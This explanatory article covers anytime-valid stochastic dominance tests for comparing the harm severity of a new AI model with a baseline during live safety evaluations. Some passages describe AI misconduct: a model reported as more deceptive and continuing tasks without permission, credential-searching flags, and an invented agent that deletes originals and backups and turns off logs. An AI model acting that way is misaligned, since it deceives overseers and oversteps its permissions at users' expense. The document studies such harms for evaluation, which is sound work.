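# Anytime-valid tests of stochastic dominance for comparing the harm severity of AI models

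## Comparing a new model's harms with a baseline's while the evaluation runs

An anytime-valid test of stochastic dominance statistically compares two streams of measurements while they are still coming in. In AI safety testing, each measurement is a harm severity score, which grades how harmful one response or action by a model is, usually on a short ordered scale where higher grades mean worse harm. One stream comes from a baseline model, usually the version already in use, and the other from a new model that may replace it. The test raises an alarm once the data show that the new model exceeds some level of severity more often than the baseline does. "Stochastic dominance" means that the test compares the models at every severity level instead of comparing their averages. "Anytime-valid" means that the limit on the test's errors holds at every moment, so evaluators can look at the results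 after each response and stop when they choose.

Much of the data needed for such a test already exists. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes the routine at the major AI laboratories before a release: staff assemble prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, score the responses, and compare the results with those of earlier versions or with fixed limits. The published figures are mostly totals for a finished batch. A monitor would use the same kind of scores during the testing, while people can still change its course.

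### Live evaluations and the decisions that depend on them

In a live evaluation, both models answer prompts, a person or another model grades the responses one at a time, and people watch the results as they come in. Each prompt that goes to both models yields one comparison, consisting of a score X for the baseline and a score Y for the new model. The people watching may stop early if the answer looks clear or extend the run if it doesn't. If the new model is already serving users, they may also roll it back, returning the baseline to service.

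OpenAI ran a large paired comparison before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation fixed and had both Astra and the baseline, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, produce a new final turn. A language model simulated the software tools, returning plausible outputs. An automated monitor then rated the severity of each final turn from 0 to 4. The card gives totals for the whole batch, but OpenAI could have fed the same scores to a live monitor one task at a time.

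Developers run their own safety evaluations and also give outside organisations early access. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a safety lab that had three days with a near-final version. A developer can change the system in response to results while an evaluation is under way. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such case. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received access to a later OpenAI model on October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. An early variant, running without the separate filters that normally surround the model, had rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request, and released the model on November 17. Variants with the full production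 safeguards had refused the task throughout.

Evaluations inform decisions other than public release. OpenAI also required alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as people intend, before employees could use Astra internally. A period of restricted use followed, and a monitoring system paged staff who could stop a running job.

Safety results can also stop a launch. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes carried on with tasks without asking permission. The article mentions no formal statistical test behind the decision.

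### Severity scales

A severity scale distinguishes a slightly misleading summary from a wiped database, when a yes-or-no label would count both as equally harmful. The table shows a five-level scale, with invented examples for an AI agent asked to remove duplicate files from a company's cloud storage.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agent removes the duplicates and gives an accurate account of its work |
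| 1 | Low | The agent overstates how carefully it checked the files |
| 2 | Medium | The agent changes the sharing settings of an unrelated folder, which staff can reverse |
| 3 | High | The agent deletes original files without approval |
| 4 | Critical | The agent deletes the originals and their backups, and turns off the logs that would reveal the loss |

Organisations define these severity levels differently. On the scale that OpenAI used for Astra, level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 applies only when the behaviour is part of a broader plan at odds with what people want. OpenAI's monitor might therefore rate the last row of the table as a 3. Comparing two models makes sense only if both are scored with the same rubric.

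The numbers on such a scale only show order. Level 4 is worse than level 3, and level 3 is worse than level 2, but nobody has established that the two steps are the same size, or that one critical response does as much damage as four low ones. The numbers are chosen partly for convenience. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) started with a Microsoft scale from 0 to 7 and merged neighbouring levels into four: safe, low, medium and high. Raw scores of 0 and 1 received the same grade, while 1 and 2 received different grades, although each pair is one point apart.

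Averages depend on these arbitrary numbers. Suppose two models each give 1,000 responses. The first produces 40 at level 1, the second produces 10 at level 4 ("critical"), and all other responses score 0. Both averages are 0.04. If "critical" were scored as 10 instead of 4, the second model's average would rise to 0.10 and the first model's would stay at 0.04, even though the responses were the same. The share of responses above a given level does not depend on the numbers assigned to the levels. In this example, 1% of the second model's responses are critical and none of the first model's are, under either scoring.

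Most harm scores are zero, and the worst ones are very rare. In OpenAI's comparison, 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of the baseline's were flagged at level 1 or 2. At level 3 or above, the counts were 34 for Astra and 73 for the baseline, or about one task in 1,600 and one in 740. Neither model produced a level 4 flag. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,250 responses from two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. Human annotators graded 1,109 of the responses safe, 95 low, 39 medium and 7 high. Almost nine in ten were safe even though annotators had written the prompts to cover four kinds of harm at every level of severity. Because the prompts were written that way, the counts don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

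With this shape, the severity levels that matter most to a release decision have the least data, and the plentiful low-level scores can easily outweigh them in any single summary number. Severity is also only one aspect of harm. OpenAI found that Astra drew fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. A comparison of severity alone, with all kinds of harm pooled, would not reveal such a shift.

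### Distributions, errors and independence

A distribution is a full account of how often each score occurs. The counts from Hu and colleagues make a convenient example:

| Severity | Share at this level | Share at or below | Share above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (safe) | 88.72% | 88.72% | 11.28% |
| 1 (low) | 7.60% | 96.32% | 3.68% |
| 2 (medium) | 3.12% | 99.44% | 0.56% |
| 3 (high) | 0.56% | 100% | 0% |

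The third column is the cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(z) = P(X ≤ z), which gives the probability that a score is no higher than a threshold z. The last column, 1 − F(z), is the probability that a score exceeds z. Because high scores are bad here, the safer model has the higher CDF. On the five-level scale, "high or critical" means a score above the threshold z = 2.

The table describes only the responses that annotators graded. An evaluator wants to know about the much larger set of responses a model would give, and uses a hypothesis test to account for chance in the sample. The test treats a claim, called the null hypothesis, as true until the data count strongly enough against it. The monitor's null hypothesis is that the new model is no worse than the baseline, meaning that it exceeds no threshold more often than the baseline does. An alarm means that the monitor has rejected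 this hypothesis.

In an invented example, ten responses have been rated high or critical in severity after 5,000 tasks, seven from the new model and three from the baseline, each on a different task. If the two models were equally prone to such harm, each of the ten responses would be equally likely to come from either model, and the new model would produce seven or more of them about 17% of the time. An evaluator who raised an alarm on this evidence would be relying on a difference that chance could easily produce.

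The false alarm rate, α (alpha), is the highest probability of an alarm that evaluators will tolerate when the null is true. At the common choice of 0.05, a developer that tested twenty new models, none worse than its baseline, would average at most one false alarm. In a live evaluation, α must limit the probability of a false alarm over the whole run, however many times people check the results. Ordinary tests do not guarantee this, because each extra check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real difference.

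Power is the probability of an alarm when the new model is worse. It rises with the size of the difference and the number of comparisons, and it falls when evaluators set a lower α. The invented split of seven to three shows why power is low at the top of the scale. At the rates OpenAI measured for level 3 and above, 5,000 tasks would produce on average about seven flags for the model with more of them and three for the other. With so few flags, a real twofold difference can look like chance. Over all 54,218 tasks the split was 73 to 34. If the tasks were independent, two equally harmful models would produce a gap that wide in well under one in a thousand evaluations.

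A run with no harmful responses can also carry little information. Kaur considers a set of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used public benchmark AdvBench. A model that causes harm once in 1,000 prompts would get through the set with a clean record about 59% of the time, and a model with half that rate would do so about 77% of the time, so a clean record hardly separates them. At a harm rate of 1%, 458 prompts without a failure are enough to shift the odds tenfold towards a model with half that rate. For the same reason, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a new model is safe. The model may be no worse than the baseline, or the evaluation may have been too short to show that it is worse.

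These calculations assume that the comparisons are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Independent" means that, given the underlying rates, the result of one comparison gives no information about the next. "Identically distributed" means that those rates stay the same throughout. An evaluation would meet both conditions if it drew each prompt at random from a fixed pool, gave it to two unchanging models with no memory of earlier prompts, and graded every answer in the same way. Independence is required only between pairs of scores, so the two scores within a pair may be related, for example because a provocative prompt can lead both models to give more harmful answers.

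Real evaluations depart from this picture. Twenty rewordings of one successful attack are not twenty independent pieces of evidence. The variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested first behaved differently from the one OpenAI sent after the preliminary findings, so scores from the two would not have the same distribution. Graders also make mistakes. OpenAI says that every level 4 flag its monitor has raised, outside artificial tests of the monitor, has been a false positive.

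Monitoring harm severity therefore raises two questions. How can a test compare two models at every threshold, after every graded response, and still keep its false alarm rate below α? And do harm scores from AI models meet the conditions for that guarantee, given that prompts repeat, attackers adapt, systems change and graders make mistakes?

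## What it means for one harm distribution to dominate another

To compare two models at every threshold is to compare their whole distributions, and statisticians have a standard relation for this. The new model's severity Y first-order stochastically dominates the baseline's severity X if Y exceeds every threshold at least as often as X does:

P(Y > z) ≥ P(X > z) for every threshold z.

The CDF gives the probability of not exceeding z, so the same condition can be written as F_Y(z) ≤ F_X(z) for every z. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) defines dominance by CDFs and builds a sequential test on that definition. With harm scores, the dominant model is the worse one, unlike in economics, where outcomes are usually profits or incomes and the dominant option is better. The monitor's null hypothesis, that the new model is no worse, is therefore that X dominates Y.

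One way to picture dominance is to sort 1,000 responses from each model from mildest to most severe and compare them rank by rank. If the new model's response is at least as severe at every rank, its sample dominates the baseline's. Kamihigashi and Stachurski (2024), in *Partial Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport*, start from a general version of this fact, that Y dominates X exactly when some pairing of the two distributions makes Y at least as large as X with probability 1. The pairing is hypothetical and need not match responses to the same prompt, so the dominant model may still give the milder answer to many prompts.

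### Expected harm without agreed weights

Suppose someone assigns an amount of harm h(k) to each severity level k, with the one rule that a higher level never counts for less. Y dominates X exactly when the expected harm E[h(Y)] is at least E[h(X)] for every such h. On the five-level scale the proof is short. Let d₁ = h(1) − h(0) be the extra harm in going from level 0 to level 1, and define d₂, d₃ and d₄ in the same way for the later steps. A response picks up each step that its score reaches, so

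E[h(Y)] = h(0) + d₁P(Y ≥ 1) + d₂P(Y ≥ 2) + d₃P(Y ≥ 3) + d₄P(Y ≥ 4).

None of the steps is negative, so if every probability on the right is at least as high for Y as for X, the total is too. Now suppose that Y reaches level 3 less often than X. Someone who counts levels 3 and 4 as one unit of harm, and everything below as zero, will then find less expected harm under Y. So Y has at least as much expected harm as X for every choice of non-negative steps only if Y reaches each level at least as often as X.

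Dominance suits ordinal scores because, if Y dominates X, evaluators who disagree about the weights will still all find at least as much expected harm in the new model. Researchers who compare happiness surveys face the same difficulty, because nobody knows how far "very happy" is from "pretty happy". According to *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019), the order of two groups' average scores stays the same under every increasing rescaling of the answers if and only if one group's distribution dominates the other's.

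The result covers only harm functions that give each level a single value. A level usually spans a range of harms, so two models with equal rates of critical responses could differ in how bad those responses are. Happiness surveys have the same problem. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, treat each answer as an interval of underlying happiness and conclude that the conditions for ranking average happiness without further assumptions are "strong and unlikely to be ever satisfied". Similarly, dominance between harm scores carries over to the underlying harm only as far as the scores capture it.

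### Fewer harms, but worse ones

The following invented example will serve for the rest of the discussion. The table gives the probability that a response reaches each level.

| Severity reached | Baseline | New model |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 (low) | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| At least 2 (medium) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| At least 3 (high) | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 4 (critical) | 0.002 | 0.006 |

In 1,000 responses, the new model gives on average 80 harmful ones, compared with 100 for the baseline. But it gives 20 that are high or critical in severity, compared with 10 for the baseline, and 6 that are critical, compared with 2.

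The scores are whole numbers, so reaching level 3 is the same as exceeding the threshold z = 2. At z = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the baseline's CDF is 0.900, 0.960, 0.990 and 0.998, and the new model's is 0.920, 0.960, 0.980 and 0.994. The new model's CDF is higher at z = 0 but lower at z = 2 and 3, so the curves cross and neither model dominates the other.

The average score is the sum of each column, which comes to 0.152 for the baseline and 0.146 for the new model. An evaluator who compared averages would report a slight improvement. With general weights, the new model's expected harm minus the baseline's is

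−0.020d₁ + 0.010d₃ + 0.004d₄.

If every step has weight 1, the difference is −0.006. If the step from high to critical has more than 2.5 times the weight of each other step, the difference is positive and the new model is worse. We cannot determine the right weights by collecting more data.

The monitor should still raise an alarm here, because the no-worse null is false at z = 2 and z = 3. The alarm would not mean that the new model dominates the baseline, because the baseline does worse at z = 0. After an alarm, evaluators would have to decide whether the drop in low-level harm makes up for the rise in severe harm.

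With only two levels, harmful and harmless, there is a single threshold, so dominance reduces to comparing two rates. The CDFs cannot cross, and one model dominates unless the rates are equal. Which model dominates can depend on which scores count as harmful. If any score above 0 counts, the new model looks better, with a harmful rate of 8% against 10%. If only scores of 3 and 4 count, the new model looks worse, with twice the harmful rate of the other model.

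The harm distributions of two real models need not cross. In OpenAI's counts, GPT-6 Astra did no worse than the older model at z = 0, 2 or 3. We can't check z = 1 because the counts combine levels 1 and 2.

### Means, quantiles and tail averages

If one model's harm distribution dominates another's, its mean, every quantile and every tail average are at least as high. Any one of these numbers alone is not enough to establish dominance.

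A quantile is the score that a given share of responses does not exceed. In the running example, the 95th percentile is 1 for both models, so an evaluator who looked only at that percentile would see no difference. But the 99th percentile is 2 for the baseline and 3 for the new model. Comparing the quantiles at every percentage is equivalent to comparing the CDFs, so it is a way to check dominance.

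A tail average, also called expected shortfall or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean score of the worst responses, such as the worst 5%. The worst 5% average 2.04 for the baseline and 2.32 for the new model, but the order reverses for the worst 10%, which average 1.52 for the baseline and 1.46 for the new model. Like the ordinary mean, tail averages also depend on the numbers assigned to the severity levels.

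Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, found a disagreement of this kind between real models. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to eleven models and had three language models grade the responses for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean risk than Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.449 against 0.463, but a higher average over its worst 5% of prompts, 3.78 against 3.50, so neither model can dominate the other in that sample. This was the only such reversal among the 55 pairs of models, and it may be due to chance, since the uncertainty ranges of some closely ranked models overlapped. Even when the mean and the tail average rank two models the same way, that agreement alone does not show that one dominates the other.

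### Giving severe harms more weight

When the CDFs cross, a weaker relation may still order the two models. Economists usually turn next to second-order dominance, which compares expected values only for increasing concave functions. For money, concavity expresses risk aversion, because each extra dollar adds less benefit than the one before.

The same rule would weight severity the wrong way if applied directly to harm scores. Concavity would mean that each further step in severity adds no more harm than the last, so d₁ would be the largest step and d₄ the smallest. In the running example, the term −0.020d₁ would then always outweigh the other two. The baseline would second-order dominate the new model, so evaluators would rate the new model as no worse even though its rate of critical harm had tripled.

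The remedy is to treat the scores as losses. As *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (2024) points out, second-order dominance then turns into the increasing convex order. Y is larger than X in this order if E[h(Y)] ≥ E[h(X)] for every increasing convex h, meaning that each step up in severity adds at least as much harm as the step before. An equivalent condition is that

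E[(Y − t)₊] ≥ E[(X − t)₊] for every t,

where (Y − t)₊ is the amount by which Y exceeds t, or zero if it does not. Actuaries call this the stop-loss order. The expectation is the basic premium for an insurance contract that pays whatever part of a loss lies above t, as *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One* (2026) explains. The order also holds exactly when Y has at least as high a tail average as X at every percentage, a form that appears in *On Joint Marginal Expected Shortfall and Associated Contribution Risk Measures* (2024).

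Even this weaker order doesn't rank the two models in the running example. The baseline has the higher expected excess at t = 0 (0.152 against 0.146), but the new model has the higher one at t = 1 (0.066 against 0.052). *Variance Contracts* (2020) includes a quick check. Y is larger than X in the increasing convex order if their CDFs cross once, Y is more likely to take high values, and Y's mean is at least as high as X's. With the new model as Y, only the condition on the mean fails, by 0.006. If 9% of the new model's responses were harmful instead of 8%, and its rates at levels 2 to 4 stayed the same, its mean would be 0.156. It would then count as worse in this order, although the CDFs would still cross.

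The increasing convex order requires less agreement among evaluators than a full set of weights does, but more than first-order dominance does. Evaluators must accept that the increase in weight from one severity level to the next never shrinks as severity rises. Someone who thinks the main distinction is between no harm and any harm would reject that.

### Whether dominance is too strict

Kamihigashi and Stachurski call first-order dominance "fragile" and give the example of two normal distributions. If their spreads differ even slightly, neither dominates the other, however far apart their means are, because the wider distribution has more weight in both far tails.

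A five-level harm scale has no endless tails, but a similar problem can arise. Suppose another new model reaches levels 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.101, 0.030, 0.005 and 0.001. Compared with the baseline in the running example, it halves both the rate of critical harm and the combined rate of high and critical harm. But it also gives one more harmful response per 1,000, perhaps an agent overstating how carefully it checked some files. That excess makes the no-worse null false, and a monitor with enough data would raise an alarm. The objection is even stronger when a developer wants to show that a model is safer at every level, since one trivial excess makes that claim false.

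Restricted dominance deals with this by comparing the models only over a chosen range of thresholds. Kamihigashi and Stachurski describe a version that compares CDFs up to a given point, whereas evaluators of harm would compare everything from a given point upward. If they drop z = 0, the improved model in the last paragraph is no worse than the baseline at any remaining threshold. The same restriction also gives a clear answer in the running example. The new model ties with the baseline at the level 2 threshold and does worse at the level 3 and 4 thresholds, so its harm distribution dominates the baseline's over the restricted range. Evaluators need to choose the range before they see the data, or they could pick the thresholds that favour the conclusion they want. Restricting the range also makes it more feasible to test whether a model is safer throughout it.

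Almost dominance still compares the distributions at every threshold but allows small violations. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral, 2024) traces the idea to work by Moshe Leshno and Haim Levy in 2002. The violation ratio is the area between the CDFs where they are in the wrong order, divided by the total area between them. A ratio of 0 means full dominance. For the model with one extra harmful response per 1,000, the ratio for "the baseline dominates" is 0.001/0.017, or about 0.06, so evaluators could reasonably overlook the violation.

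The ratio works less well for rare, severe harms. In the running example, the violation of "the baseline dominates" has an area of 0.014 out of 0.034, a ratio of 0.41, compared with 0.59 in the other direction. By this measure, the new model is closer to being no worse than the baseline than to being worse. This is because its mean harm is lower, and the difference between the two areas equals the difference between the means. Baíllo and colleagues explain that almost dominance reflects the preferences of "most" decision makers, excluding those with extreme preferences. In a safety decision, the people excluded could include those who give critical harm overwhelming weight, and there may be good reason to keep them.

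Kamihigashi and Stachurski propose another measure, equal to 1 minus the largest violation at any threshold. In the running example, it is 0.99 for "the baseline dominates" and 0.98 for "the new model dominates". Both values are close to 1 because at least 90% of each model's responses are harmless, so the measure barely distinguishes the models. Restricting the thresholds answers the objection better when the harms that matter are rare.

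### Dominance in research on language models

In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) used dominance to rank models. Higher scores meant better responses, so second-order dominance gave extra weight to the worst ones, as intended. They computed a violation ratio for every pair of models and ranked each model by its average ratio, which gives every model a rank even if none fully dominates another.

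One experiment compared twelve models on 5,000 instructions, combining eight automatic measures of quality into one score per response. The quantiles gave no clear order, while the tail averages separated the models better. Mean win rate, a common ranking method, counts how often a model beats the others but doesn't measure how bad its failures are. It placed Flan-T5 sixth, while the dominance rankings placed it close to last.

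The second experiment measured toxicity in about 200,000 text completions from each of five models. First-order and second-order rankings agreed on the combined set of prompts. MosaicML's MPT 30B ranked least toxic and Meta's Llama 2 70B most toxic. Among the three Llama 2 models, toxicity rose with size.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, brought dominance into training. They started from Safe RLHF, a method that trains a model on human preferences while keeping the average harm of its responses, which they call cost, below a limit. Their own method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, the version from before this stage of training. It requires that

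∫₀¹ (Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q))₊ dq ≥ κ,

where Q(q) is the cost at quantile q and κ is a required amount of improvement. The integral adds up the gains at quantiles where the new model is less harmful, but subtracts nothing where it is more harmful. In the running example it would include the gain of 0.020 and leave out the loss of 0.014. Meeting the requirement therefore does not prove dominance, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge, though they expect the losses to shrink towards zero as training proceeds. They also tried versions that give some quantiles, mostly those with the highest costs, more weight.

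They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, three times with each of seven weightings. Their cost model rated 55% of the reference model's responses safe, against 93% for Safe RLHF, 92% for unweighted RAD and 97% for a version that put weight only on the highest costs. The same cost model had guided the training, so a second evaluation, in which GPT-4o-mini compared responses to adversarial prompts from HarmBench, is more informative. Unweighted RAD lost to Safe RLHF in 39.8% of these comparisons and won in 38.0%, with the rest ties. Five of the six weighted versions won more often than they lost, although results varied widely between runs. The gains seem to come more from the extra weight on severe outcomes than from comparing the whole distribution.

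Training can produce crossing distributions. The version based only on the highest costs had a lower tail average than Safe RLHF but a higher mean cost, so neither model dominated the other.

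## Evidence that stays valid however often it is checked

An ordinary statistical test keeps its false alarm rate only if evaluators fix the number of comparisons in advance and run the test once. People who watch a live evaluation test repeatedly and decide when to stop as results come in.

### What happens when people watch an ordinary test

Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, used data from AI agents playing poker to measure how often repeated checking produces false claims. They took 71,439 hands from 15 agent configurations and subtracted each configuration's average payoff, so that no agent had a true advantage. They then simulated 2,000 leaderboard entries, each drawing 5,000 hands from this pool. After every hand from the 30th onward, a simulated evaluator computed an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the entry's average payoff and stopped as soon as the interval excluded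 zero. Such an interval misses the true value about 5% of the time when the sample size is fixed in advance, but with repeated checking the evaluator announced a difference in 1,227 of the 2,000 entries, or 61.35%. Half of these false claims came within the first 59 hands.

The error rate climbs because chance moves the running average up and down, and the evaluator stops when it has moved far enough to look like a real difference. Successive looks share most of their data, so the total risk is smaller than the sum of the risks at each look, but it keeps growing. Ly, Boehm and colleagues, in *A Tutorial on Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, ran a standard t-test on 5,000 simulated data sets in which two groups had the same mean. About 5% of the data sets gave a false positive with one look, 10.8% with three looks, and 43.16% with 200. If the looks never end, the rate approaches 100%. Patra and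 Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, found 37.6% after 100 looks in a similar simulation.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

Anytime-valid tests measure evidence by the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. The gambler starts with $1 and makes bets that yield no profit on average if the null is true. Great wealth is therefore evidence that the null is false.

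Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, describe a bet for comparing two medical treatments that also works for harm scores at a single threshold z. For each comparison, let D be 1 if only the new model exceeds z, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 if both or neither do. The gambler stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth, between 0 and 1, on the new model being worse. The comparison then multiplies the wealth by

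E = 1 + λD.

With λ = 0.4, the wealth grows by 40% when only the new model exceeds the threshold and shrinks by 40% when only the baseline does. The expected value of D is P(Y > z) − P(X > z). Under the null hypothesis that the new model is no worse, this difference is zero or negative, so the expected value of E is at most 1. This holds however common severe responses are.

An e-variable is a statistic, like E, that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the null is true. Its observed value is called an e-value. In betting terms, an e-variable is the payoff of a $1 bet that returns at most $1 on average if the null is true.

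Over many comparisons the gambler reinvests everything, so the wealth after t comparisons is the product

W_t = E₁ × E₂ × … × E_t, with W₀ = 1.

Suppose that each factor has an expected value of at most 1 given everything seen before it. Then, under the null, the expected wealth after the next bet is never more than the current wealth:

E[W_t | past data] ≤ W_{t−1}.

Statisticians call a non-negative process that starts at 1 and has this property a test supermartingale. It describes the wealth of a gambler whose bets are all fair or unfavorable. The gambler may change λ between bets, as long as each choice is predictable, meaning that it uses only past data.

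In the invented example, seven of the ten responses rated high or critical came from the new model and three from the baseline. With λ = 0.4, the gambler's wealth is 1.4⁷ × 0.6³, or about 2.3, regardless of the order of the responses. No other fixed λ would have earned more. This small profit is weak evidence that the new model is worse.

A stopping time is a rule for deciding at each moment whether to stop, using only what has happened so far. A gambler may leave the table at any point, but cannot decide afterwards to have left an hour earlier. Ly and colleagues list many rules that qualify. Researchers may stop after 200 observations, when the money runs out, when a committee meets, after 37 extra observations that a reviewer demanded, or when the lead investigator loses patience. They do not need to write the rule down in advance.

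An e-process is a non-negative running measure of evidence against a null hypothesis. Its expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, under every distribution the null allows. Every test supermartingale is an e-process, because a gambler who cannot expect a profit from any single bet cannot expect one by choosing when to stop, but some e-processes are not test supermartingales. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe an e-process as the smallest fortune among many gamblers who see the same outcomes, each betting against a different distribution in the null. The broader definition matters because some null hypotheses cover so many distributions that no single gambler can bet usefully against all of them.

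### Why an alarm at 20 keeps false alarms below 5%

The monitor raises an alarm when the e-process reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05 and 100 for α = 0.01. Ville's inequality (Ville, 1939) guarantees that if the null is true, the probability of ever reaching this level is at most α.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Let τ be the first time that the wealth reaches 1/α. Consider a gambler who stops at τ, or after n comparisons if the wealth has not reached 1/α by then. This is a stopping time, so the gambler's expected final wealth is at most 1.
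2. Apply Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be much larger than its average. If the final wealth reached 20 more than one time in 20, those occasions alone would push the average above 1. In general, the final wealth is 1/α or more with probability at most α. The final wealth is that high exactly when the process has reached 1/α within n comparisons, so P(τ ≤ n) ≤ α.
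3. The bound is the same for every n. Letting n grow without limit gives P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

The proof does not depend on the number of looks, so an evaluator who checks after every response has the same limit on false alarms as one who checks once a week, and neither has to adjust the alarm level. The proof also uses no large-sample approximation, which helps when severe responses are rare. Ly and colleagues monitored an e-process for the t-test over 200 looks in 5,000 data sets without a true difference. The e-process crossed 20 in 3.64% of them, while the ordinary test gave a false alarm in 43.16%.

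Readers who prefer p-values can use 1 divided by the highest wealth so far, which Ramdas and colleagues show is an anytime-valid p-value. Under the null, the probability that it ever falls to 0.05 or below is at most 0.05. If the gambler's highest wealth in the seven-to-three example is 2.3, this p-value is about 0.44. It is larger than the 0.17 from the ordinary fixed-sample calculation because it allows for checking the data at any time.

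### Stopping early and carrying on

Optional stopping means that evaluators can end the run whenever they like. They can stop at an alarm, at a deadline, or when a developer withdraws the model, and the limit on false alarms still holds.

Optional continuation means collecting more data because of what the first batch showed. Suppose that 5,000 tasks leave the gambler with $6. This is suggestive but well short of the $20 needed for an alarm at α = 0.05, so the team does a second run, which on its own turns $1 into $4. The combined evidence is 6 × 4 = 24, which is enough for an alarm. The team may even design the second run after seeing the first, as long as it tests the same null and its e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier data. The team must count every run, even if the second turns $1 into 50 cents and reduces the total to $3.

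The wealth can also fall after an alarm. With λ = 0.4, the wealth rises to 20.7 if only the new model exceeds the threshold in each of the first nine discordant pairs (pairs in which exactly one model exceeds it). If only the baseline exceeds it in the tenth, the wealth drops to 12.4. The alarm is still valid, because Ville's inequality limits the probability under the null hypothesis that the wealth ever reaches 20, and a later loss does not change whether it did. But the current evidence is 12.4, and the earlier peak cannot be reported as an ordinary e-value, because the expected value of the maximum wealth can exceed 1 even when the null hypothesis is true.

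Ly and colleagues suggest treating a crossing as the first signal to consider stopping. Evaluators could instead wait until the wealth has stayed above 20 for several more comparisons, which is also a valid stopping rule. But if the new model is already deployed, waiting may expose users to more severe harm for longer. A team might restrict the model at the first crossing, then collect more data before deciding whether to roll it back permanently.

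### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to one e-process that evaluators chose before they saw the data. If a team ran ten with different values of λ and reported whichever finished highest, the probability of a false alarm could be up to ten times α. Averaging the ten e-processes avoids this problem. Ramdas and colleagues explain that a weighted average of e-processes is itself an e-process, even if they all use the same data, as long as the weights are fixed in advance. The team could split the initial dollar equally among ten gamblers and raise an alarm when their combined wealth reaches $20.

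Changing the data retrospectively also breaks the guarantee. Ly and colleagues give the example of researchers who collect 90 observations but report only the first 40 because the other 50 weakened the result. The decision to stop at 40 depends on later data, so it is not a stopping time. Staff running a harm evaluation would likewise be betting after the outcome was known if they regraded only the responses that hurt their preferred conclusion, or moved the threshold to wherever the gap between the models turned out to be largest.

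An e-value does not measure how much worse the new model is. An e-value of 20 can come from a large difference over a few comparisons or a small one over many thousands. The difference observed when the test raises an alarm tends to exaggerate the true one, because an alarm is more likely when chance has made the new model look worse than it is.

To estimate the size of the difference, evaluators need a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with, say, a 95% chance that every one contains the true value. They can build one by running an e-process against each possible value and keeping the values whose e-process has stayed below 20. Li and colleagues computed two kinds of confidence sequence at the points where their simulated evaluator had made its 1,227 false claims. The first kind contained zero every time, and the second all but once. The second kind relies on a large-sample approximation,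 and when used as a monitor on its own, it gave false positives in 10.4% of entries instead of the intended 5%. When Li and colleagues added a real advantage of 0.1 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a standard forced bet), it detected the advantage in 81.2% of entries within 5,000 hands.

An anytime-valid monitor can fail to raise an alarm even when there is a real difference. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a trial based on the death rates in RECOVERY, a large British trial of COVID-19 treatments, which were 25.7% under usual care and 22.9% with the drug dexamethasone. With 2,000 patients in each group, their e-process reached the alarm level in only 31.4% of simulated trials. Positive evidence of safety therefore requires a separate e-process, built by betting against the hypothesis that the new model is worse.

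### The cost in power

The main objection to anytime-valid tests is that they miss real differences more often than tests with a fixed plan. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives an example with 100 normally distributed observations, a true mean of 0.3 and a null value of 0. A standard test on the full sample detects the difference 91% of the time. The classic sequential test, which multiplies likelihood ratios, detects it within the same 100 observations 79% of the time, even when it is given the true mean in advance. If the mean has to be learned from the data as they arrive, the figure falls to 47%.

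The group-sequential design, the usual method in clinical trials, is a fairer competitor for a monitor. Researchers plan a maximum sample size and a set of interim looks, and divide the permitted false positive rate among the looks. The popular O'Brien–Fleming version requires very strong evidence at early looks and less at later ones. Sokolova and Sokolov compared it with an e-process in 50,000 simulated trials with up to 200 patients in each group and 20 looks. The treatment raised the response rate from 30% to 45%, and the permitted false positive rate was 2.5%, so the e-process had to reach 40.

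| Method | False positives | Power | Average patients per group when the treatment works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test at every look | 14.8% | 93.3% | 74 |
| Group-sequential design | 2.5% | 86.1% | 140 |
| E-process | 1.2% | 72.3% | 139 |

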